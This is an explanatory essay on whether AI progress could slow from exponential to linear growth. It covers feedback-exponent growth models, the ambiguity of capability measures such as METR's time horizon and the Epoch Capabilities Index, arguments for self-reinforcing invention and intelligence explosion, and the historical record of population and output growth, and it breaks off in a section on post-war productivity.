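# Could AI progress slow from exponential to linear growth? Self-reinforcing invention and the case for and against a plateau

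## What would it mean for AI progress to slow from exponential to linear?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has been roughly exponential on several measures, meaning that each has grown by about the same percentage every year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Forecasters disagree about whether such growth will continue, speed up, or become linear, with the same amount added each year. People who doubt that progress will slow argue that inventions make further inventions easier, and that it would be surprising if humanity reached its technological peak so early in its history.

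### The growth equation

Economists and AI forecasters often describe growth of this kind with a single equation, which the Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as a starting point:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is the technology level, which can represent the stock of technology or the capability or efficiency of AI. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent r determines how strongly the current level affects the speed of improvement. When r is 0, A^r is always 1, so existing technology gives no help and the level rises by k every year, which is linear growth. When r is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than any exponential. When r is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth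 rate keeps rising and growth is super-exponential.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. All four curves below then set off at the same speed.

| Feedback exponent r | Level after t years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 + 0.5t | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.25t)² | 2.25 | 3.06 | 12.25 |
| 1 (exponential) | e^(0.5t) | 2.72 | 4.48 | about 148 |
| 1.5 (super-exponential) | 1 / (1 − 0.25t)² | 4 | 16 | none: infinite at year 4 |

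After two years, the linear and exponential curves are still close enough that it's hard to tell them apart with a noisy measurement, but after ten years they differ by a factor of about 25.

The infinite value in the last row comes from the equation and is not a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation stops matching reality at some earlier date but may fit well over a large range of capability until then. Some super-exponential curves never reach an infinite value. For example, a quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would eventually overtake every exponential but still be finite on every date.

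The equation has no ceiling in it. Even a negative r, where each improvement makes the next one harder, leaves the level rising: with r = −1 and the same starting values, A reaches 3.3 after ten years and 10 after 99 years. To get a plateau, modellers have to add a term. The most familiar version is the logistic equation, which produces an S-curve:

rate of improvement = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the height of the plateau. While A is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation is nearly the same as the one for exponential growth. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and so does growth. With k = 0.5 again and a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve reaches 12.05 after five years, compared with 12.18 for a pure exponential. After ten years the values are 129 and 148. The S-curve grows fastest at half its final height, shortly before year 14. By year 20 it has nearly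 levelled off at 957, while the exponential has passed 22,000.

If we raise the ceiling to a million, the S-curve and the exponential both round to 148.4 after ten years. We can therefore learn very little from a decade of clean exponential data about where a ceiling lies, or whether there is one. An observer could also easily mistake the middle of the S-curve for steady linear growth with no end in sight. As the curve climbs from 30% to 70% of its final height, which takes nearly three and a half years in this example, it stays within 16% of its top speed.

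### Three things that "slowing" can mean

"Progress is slowing" can mean that the percentage growth rate is falling, that the yearly gain is falling, or that the level has stopped rising. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In linear growth, only the percentage rate falls. The linear curve in the example climbs from 1 to 1.5 in its first year, a gain of 50%. In its tenth year it climbs from 5.5 to 6, a gain of 9%, and in its hundredth from 50.5 to 51, a gain of about 1%. It gains 0.5 every year and rises without limit. The percentage rate can fall even while the yearly gains grow. The curve with r = 0.5 adds 0.56 in its first year and 1.69 in its tenth, although its percentage rate drops the whole time.

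With r = −1 the yearly gain also falls, from 0.41 in the first year to 0.15 in the tenth, but the level keeps rising. It would stop rising only if there were a ceiling such as K. Ord notes that a curve bends towards a sloping straight line if the yearly gain is capped, and towards a flat line if the level is capped.

Progress can also remain quick by ordinary standards after switching from exponential to linear growth. If the exponential curve in the table became a straight line at year 10, keeping its speed at that point, the level would rise by about 74 a year. Over the following decade it would multiply sixfold to about 890, whereas continued exponential growth would have taken it to 22,000. Whether that counts as a dramatic slowdown depends on whether one compares it with past progress or with the exponential forecast.

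The two reasons for doubting a slowdown bear on different claims. The argument from self-reinforcing invention depends on how large r is. The argument that AI is unlikely to peak early is a reason to doubt that progress will stop, but it is consistent with a long period of linear growth.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

So far A has been a number for which 2 means twice as much as 1. Nobody has a number like that for AI capability, and without one, the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, for example, a lead of d points in Elo rating corresponds to odds of winning of 10^(d/400) to 1. A lead of 400 points means ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. A program that gained 100 points a year would be improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength would grow by 78% a year, doubling about every 14 months.

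The same progress can be described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Ord points out that papers have contrasted chess programs, which supposedly improve "only" linearly, with other areas of AI, although an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. If that measure grows exponentially, as e^(kt), its logarithm, kt, grows linearly.

A halt in progress is easier to establish than a change from exponential to linear growth, because when a quantity stops rising, so does its logarithm. Scales with a built-in maximum are the exception. If a system's success rate on some kind of task goes from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, the percentage flattens out just below 100, while the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. Ord notes that a measure of this sort can go to infinity when the success rate reaches 100%.

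Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, have such a maximum, and even below it, equal gains in score can reflect unequal gains in ability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points there means 60 more solved problems, which could come from a broad improvement in mathematical ability or from a single new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Scores like these can roughly rank two models, but they are a poor basis for saying that progress has sped up or slowed down.

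Measuring inputs does not settle whether progress is exponential or linear. Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth rates of hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of capability requires) and estimate that what they call effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. That growth would produce exponential progress if capability rises in proportion to compute, but linear progress if each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. They consider either outcome, or anything in between, possible.

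### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two measures dominate the debate about the pace of AI. The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR obtained it for a suite of 228 software tasks. Professional engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task; for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempted the tasks on its own, several times over, and an automatic scorer marked the results. In its simplest form, the curve that links the two is

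log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

where a is higher for more capable models and b describes how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, which puts the time horizon at 2^(a/b). For GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, it comes to about four minutes.

A time horizon of four hours refers to tasks that take people about four hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish far faster than people do. METR (2026) explains this and several other limits in a note by one of the measure's originators. The estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The estimates also hold only for the kind of task in the suite, and on visual computer use the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter. A doubling of the horizon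 does not double the share of work that people can hand over, partly because some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are probably too long, because the testers knew less about each task than a professional doing similar work would.

Equal proportional gains in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

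In November 2026, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

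The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the work of the research group Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. The method resembles Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, and the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known results together. Any single benchmark levels off near 100%, but harder benchmarks can take over from it, so the index has no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the scale has no true zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Percentage growth rates are meaningless for the same reason, so one can ask whether the ECI's yearly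 gain is changing, but not whether the ECI itself is growing exponentially. The index can also misjudge models, because a highly specialised model can score low despite excelling in its own field, and developers can tune their models to the benchmarks.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, the same kind of relationship as in Elo. If models gained a steady 10 points a year and that correspondence held, the ECI would rise in a straight line while the time horizon quadrupled every year. If the pace halved to 5 points a year, the ECI would still rise in a straight line, only less steeply, and the time horizon would still grow exponentially, doubling every year instead of every six months. If the time horizon itself grew linearly, the ECI would rise more and more slowly. A time horizon that started at 8 hours and grew by 8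 hours a year would take one year to double, two years to double again and four years to double a third time, with each doubling corresponding to the same 5-point gain.

Which scale is closer to the truth is disputed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, another essay from the same forum, argues against reading the time horizon literally. The time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so the exponential curve may reflect how humans work more than how AI improves. The horizon also rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would outweigh all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe of general capability, though less absurd for economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour. The ECI is not a neutral measure either,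 because the spacing of its points depends on the assumption that every benchmark's scores follow the same logistic shape.

Nguyen and Fithian stress that the time-horizon estimates don't use release dates, so nothing in the method forces the horizon to rise exponentially over time. The growth in minutes is still a real finding, even though treating minutes as the unit of capability is a choice.

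### What a claim of a slowdown has to specify

Anyone who claims that AI progress is slowing therefore has to say which quantity is slowing, on which scale, and over which period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 197 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days for the trend since 2023, and 89 days for the trend since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. A testable claim would be that the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon, on an unchanged set of tasks, was longer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2025 and 2026.

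## Why might each invention speed up the next?

The argument that technology feeds on itself has a strong popular version in Reason's *Ideas Having Sex* (2010), where the writer Matt Ridley called innovation a feedback loop and stagnation impossible in a world where people freely exchange ideas. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Inventors work with the tools, ideas and machines that earlier inventors left them.
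2. A new invention adds to this stock, which makes later inventions quicker or cheaper.
3. AI systems are inventions of this kind, because researchers use them to build better AI systems.
4. Therefore, AI progress will stay exponential or become even faster.

The premises are plausible. Ord notes that researchers have already used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, to multiply matrices more efficiently and to help write the code of new AI systems. But the conclusion does not follow, because the premises suggest only that the feedback exponent r is above 0, and exponential growth requires an r of 1.

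Under the growth equation, each doubling of the technology level takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is half as long when r is 2, but 1.41 times as long when r is 0.5. Inventions still speed up later ones when r is 0.5, because the speed of improvement rises by 41% each time the level doubles. But each doubling requires twice as much improvement as the last, so it takes longer.

Even a positive r is not certain. Inventors may have better tools than their predecessors but also face harder problems, and r is the net effect of both. Whether r is above 0, or above 1, depends on how much the tools help relative to the added difficulty.

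### Better tools for research

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, writing for VoxEU, argues that science depends on technology because scientists need instruments to see what would otherwise be invisible. The scientific revolution of the 17th century relied on the telescope, the microscope, the barometer and the vacuum pump. In the 1820s Joseph J. Lister developed a microscope with achromatic lenses, which helped make the germ theory of disease possible. X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, was crucial to the discovery of the structure of DNA forty years later, and molecular biologists now use machines that sequence DNA.

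Economists such as Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen suspect that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr replied that science builds "taller and taller ladders" to reach the rest. But invention speeds up only if the tools science provides improve faster than the remaining inventions get harder, so it could slow down even if each new tool is better than the last.

Later inventors also have to hear of an invention before it can help them. Ridley gives the example of Hero of Alexandria, who built a steam engine in the first century AD. News of it travelled so slowly that it may never have reached anyone who designed carts. Printing, encyclopaedias, journals and searchable databases have since made knowledge far easier to find. Ridley cites a survey of 46 major inventions in which the time before a competitor produced the first copy fell from 33 years in 1895 to three years in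 1975. Such gains are limited, because speeding up a search that already takes a fraction of a second saves little time.

For most of history the feedback was weak, and inventions accumulated for centuries without setting off sustained growth. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2003) points out that medieval Europeans invented movable type, spectacles and the mechanical clock, but that such inventions added little to total output. Mokyr thinks the main reason is that people before 1750 knew too little about why their techniques worked. They smelted iron without metallurgy and made dyes without organic chemistry. Ridley gives science much less credit and stresses that tinkering businessmen, not scientists, invented the machines that transformed cotton spinning.

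Mokyr also argues that inventors will not run out of problems, because solving one tends to create others. Antibiotics kill bacteria until the bacteria become resistant, and doctors then need new antibiotics. Nitrogen fertiliser helped to avert famine but polluted groundwater and fed algal blooms. This is a reason to expect invention to continue, but hardly a reason to expect it to accelerate, since chemists who replace a failed antibiotic spend part of their effort restoring what the old one could do. Mokyr grants, however, that no automatic mechanism turns better science into better technology.

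### New ideas from old ones

Ideas can be raw material for new ideas as well as tools. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to create new ones. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of ideas more than quadruples the number of pairs. If a combination can include two or more ideas, ten ideas allow 1,013 combinations and twenty allow 1,048,555.

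If people could examine every combination of existing ideas, and a fixed share proved useful, growth would become explosive. An example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. One pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, bringing the stock to 149. This creates 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61 ideas, for a total of 210. The stock then rises to about 320, 600, 1,900 and 19,000. Growth looks roughly exponential up to the fifth period, with little sign that it is about to become much faster.

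Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a combinatorial model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have combined and modified earlier goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years. The process produces a very long period of slow change and then, with probability one, a sudden takeoff.

Weitzman reached a more cautious conclusion, that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form. Suppose one combination in a hundred is useful and researchers have the time and money to test 1,000 a year. They will gain ten useful ideas a year, so the stock of ideas will grow linearly. If testing capacity instead grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, the stock will grow exponentially. In either case, the number of untested combinations makes no difference as long as they do not run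 out.

Even if every combination could be tested, most may be poor and the excellent ones extremely rare. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, treats ideas as recipes and the quality of each recipe as a random draw. If quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, recipes become steadily rarer as quality rises. The best of the 1,013 recipes possible with ten ingredients then has an expected quality of about 7.5, and the best of the 1,048,555 possible with twenty has an expected quality of about 14.4. Going from ten ingredients to twenty therefore allows about a thousand times as many recipes but only about doubles the expected quality of the best one.

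In this example, technology improves roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, so it grows exponentially only if the number of ingredients does. Jones shows more generally that when the number of draws from standard thin-tailed distributions like this one grows combinatorially, the economy grows exponentially rather than exploding.

### Machines that can do research

The feedback could be much stronger if an invention could do research itself. The statistician I. J. Good argued this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument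 explains why a machine might design a better one, but not how much better the new machine would be or how long it would take to design.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on the process. At that time the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists, so that once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the halving time would drop to two years. The model has two equations:

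yearly growth of the research community = yearly spending × computing power per dollar

percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the research community

In Solomonoff's model, more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers. The number of researchers and computing power per dollar both reach infinity in a finite time, however low the spending. This takes 4.62 years if a year's spending at the initial price buys as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending, and 21.51 years with a hundredth, which is less than five times the original 4.62. As the process continues, the feedback exponent for computing power per dollar approaches 1.5.

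Solomonoff did not expect a literal infinity, but thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. Ord gives a simpler version of the model, with r = 2, in which AI systems do all the research needed to double computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite in the model.

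Both versions assume that a research community of fixed size, working at a fixed speed, would keep improving computers at the same percentage rate for ever. Under this assumption, progress is exponential even without AI, and any help from AI makes it super-exponential. Solomonoff acknowledged that the assumption was uncertain. The trend had continued only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, Solomonoff wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Ord adds that engineers have in fact needed more and more labour and capital to sustain the growth in computing power.

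#### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) proposed a general law of accelerating technological progress. He regards technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the more capable methods of one stage to create the next. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new one then takes over, so overall growth stays exponential. In computing, he counts five such technologies since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over.

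Kurzweil's mathematical model also has two equations:

computing power = constant × knowledge of how to build computers

yearly growth of knowledge = constant × computing power

Together they make knowledge grow in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. But this assumes that doubling the knowledge doubles the computing power. If doubling the power took four times as much knowledge, better computers would still produce knowledge faster, and more knowledge would still lead to better computers, but computing power would rise by the same amount every year. A feedback loop in which every improvement helps produce the next can therefore result in exactly linear growth.

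Kurzweil considered the original assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For instance, if a better circuit and a better processor design each raise a computer's power by some factor, a machine with both gains the product of the two factors. This is a good reason to expect large gains from a given number of new ideas, but it doesn't establish how much harder each new idea will be to find.

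Kurzweil also believed that computing was growing faster than exponentially. In data on 49 machines, the doubling time of computing speed per dollar fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001. To reproduce this, Kurzweil added exponentially growing spending to the model, so the extra acceleration comes partly from money. He explains the spending as another feedback, since people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but in the equations spending grows at a set rate.

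The claim that new technologies take over from old ones raises a similar difficulty. For a series of S-curves to add up to exponential growth, each technology has to multiply performance by about as much as the one before, in about the same time. If each added only the same amount, the series would climb in a straight line. Kurzweil counts four handovers in computing, which are evidence that a successor can arrive in time, but they are a small sample. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call “peak ideas”*, claims more modestly that, in technology as a whole, some areas of innovation may slow down but people will keep discovering new ones. That would prevent a plateau but wouldn't guarantee exponential growth.

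#### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs Good's argument and names its "most crucial assumption" the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 25 such steps intelligence has risen more than tenfold, and after 100 steps almost 14,000-fold.

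This is exponential growth per generation of machines, and also per year if every generation takes equally long. Chalmers gets acceleration by adding the idea that machines also become faster. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, the generations take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and there is no limit to the number that fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point, but thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be anywhere near that point.

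Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious way in which the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still design a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The outcome depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each generation's gain were instead 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), intelligence would rise without limit, although it would take about 620 generations to double.

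In defence of the thesis, Chalmers suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence is more likely to lead to a next gain of well over 10%. Relatively small differences between people, such as those between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce large differences in what they design. This example supports the idea that a little more intelligence can matter a great deal, but it does not test the thesis, which concerns a long series of designers, each of whom has to improve on a better machine than the last one did.

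Chalmers also notes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. To avoid relying on a single measure, he restates the argument in terms of any ability that helps create more of itself. Programming is a natural candidate, because better programmers may be able to write programs that program even better. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they are linked to programming. An explosion in programming skill could bring rapid progress in science without comparable progress in making peace.

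### The missing premise

The self-reinforcement argument therefore also needs the premise that doubling the technology level at least doubles the speed of improvement, even if outside inputs such as human researchers and money stay constant. In the growth equation, this means r must be at least 1. Solomonoff and Kurzweil assume this in their equations, and Chalmers defends it as a thesis about intelligence. Mokyr's examples do not establish it, and Weitzman's combinations establish it only if the capacity to test them keeps pace with their number.

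In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy uses a thought experiment to show that each invention may not speed up the next, even when machines do all the inventing. Clancy pictures technology as a staircase. Each step increases the energy a civilisation can use tenfold and takes twice as much inventive work as the step before. If each step also lets people build ten times as many robot inventors, a step that takes a century is followed by one that takes twenty years and then one that takes four. If each step only doubles the number of robots, every step takes equally long, and energy use grows exponentially. If each step increases the number of robots by half, every step takes a third longer than the last, even though there are more robots.

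In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the reasons for scepticism. Chalmers claims only that there is a reasonable initial case for the proportionality thesis. Neither the logic of self-improvement nor the number of possible combinations can settle this dispute, because both are compatible with an r above or below 1.

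The exponent may also differ between fields. Ridley declares stagnation impossible, but he describes transport as having diminishing returns. In 2010 each additional megabit of communication was cheaper than the last, but engineers had to work harder and harder for each extra mile per gallon. Jets flew no faster than in the 1970s, even though aircraft designers had plenty of help from other inventions, including far better computers. Much of the progress in air travel came from budget airlines, which made flying affordable for many more people.

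## Has technology grown exponentially in the past?

Technology has not followed a single exponential curve. Over thousands of years, population and economic output grew faster than exponentially. In the United States since the Second World War, the usual measure of technology has grown linearly, rising by about the same amount every year. Most individual technologies follow S-curves. The evidence is indirect because researchers infer the level of technology from how many people it could feed or how much output it made possible.

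### Population over a million years

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the idea that a larger population invents more. His model assumes that technology limited population for most of history. If farmers found a way to grow more food, the population rose until people were about as poor as before. The model also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. In the simplest version:

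percentage growth rate of technology = constant × population

percentage growth rate of population = constant × percentage growth rate of technology

More people have more ideas, which increase food production, which supports more people. Combined, the equations imply that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. If population replaces A in the growth equation, the feedback exponent r is 2, so growth is super-exponential.

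Kremer compared this with estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. On average, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more yearly growth, and this relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

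Population and technology could have accelerated together for some other reason, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have invented more by 1500, when contact resumed.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
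|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions' technology followed the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If size made no difference, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The match suggests that size mattered, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and soil. When Kremer set the model's constant to match the Old World, the model predicted less than a sixth of the estimated population density for the Americas.

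#### What the acceleration says about invention

The population record does not show that each invention made the next one easier. In a more general version of Kremer's model, research output depends on existing technology raised to some exponent. If that exponent is 0, each person adds the same absolute amount to technology whatever others have already invented. Population still grows super-exponentially in that case, because better technology supports more people and therefore more inventors.

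To explain the record without any role for population, the rate of invention would have to rise with about the fourth power of the level of technology. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which with an exponent of 4 would have raised its growth rate eightfold. No such increase occurred, and Kremer concludes that the exponent cannot be above 1. He estimates it at 0.4 by combining the long record with assumed modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population. With a fixed number of inventors, an exponent of 0.4 means that technology grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

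#### The fall in birth rates

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data. They extended it and announced, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

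Kremer argues that technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. When he adds this to the model, population growth first accelerates and then declines because of wealth rather than famine. Better technology then no longer automatically leads to more inventors, which removes the part of the feedback loop that had made growth super-exponential.

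### World output: separate growth modes or one smooth curve?

Once population stops tracking technology, economic output is a better guide to it. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models world output over two million years as a series of exponentials. Each exponential, or mode, represents a way of life with its own constant growth rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows much faster than the rest, and eventually dominates. One version of the model adds four exponentials, and another blends three, allowing some transitions to be more gradual than others.

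| Growth mode | Doubling time, four added exponentials | Doubling time, three blended exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The sum of four exponentials differs from the data by 1.8% on average. The best single super-exponential curve, which becomes infinite in 2004, differs by 10%. The sum has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers, far more than the single curve.

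Hanson prefers the blended version, in which the industrial mode becomes the larger part of the economy only around 2020 and output eventually doubles every 6.3 years. He attributes the slower doubling time around 2000, roughly 15 years, to a long, unfinished transition. Growth has not sped up since then. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson also estimates that if the next mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, output will double every one to three weeks. This extrapolation rests on three past transitions, including the one from the evolution of larger animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

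Roodman instead fitted one continuous curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, when output rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. His equation lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy for the next. Starting from 2019, the fitted equation gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman takes this as a sign that such growth is unstable and could lead to an explosion or a collapse, though he does not expect output to become infinite.

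He also tested whether the equation could predict each output figure from the earlier ones. Using data up to 1700, he simulated many possible histories up to 1820, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be scattered evenly. The industrial revolution was therefore a sharper break than a smooth curve allows, and recent growth has been slower than the curve implies.

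### The weakness of the ancient data

Kremer's, Hanson's and Roodman's findings of acceleration are not independent of one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that the output series Hanson used combines Kremer's population figures with modern estimates of income. Kremer's figures come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman also treats output before 1800 as depending mostly on population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

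Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Modest errors in the population figures can change whether growth appears to have sped up. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which imply that growth sped up from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, at 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. An error of this size is quite possible, because one alternative dataset in Kremer's own appendix puts that year's population at 300 million.

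Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly accelerated around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. A commenter accepted that the data for the year 1 are too noisy to be of much use, but pointed out that three separate exponentials need more assumptions than one accelerating curve and fit the data after 1500 badly. Removing poor data leaves less evidence for either view.

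Kremer anticipated part of the problem. He argued that large percentage errors in the earliest population figures hardly matter, because growth was close to zero on any estimate, and he found the same pattern in three other datasets. This is good evidence that growth is far faster now than in prehistory, but it does little to show whether growth accelerated steadily in between. Even Hanson, whose model depends on distinct eras, calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias.

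Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman argued that long-run growth can be super-exponential without being as steep as in Kremer's model. He estimated that the growth rate of world output rose in proportion to output to the power 0.55, which makes r about 1.55, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

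### Linear growth since the Second World War

The data for the twentieth century are much better. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts growth in GDP per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. This is roughly exponential, but GDP per person can rise when workers get more machines, even if technology does not improve. To isolate technology, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital. Most growth models assume that TFP grows exponentially too.

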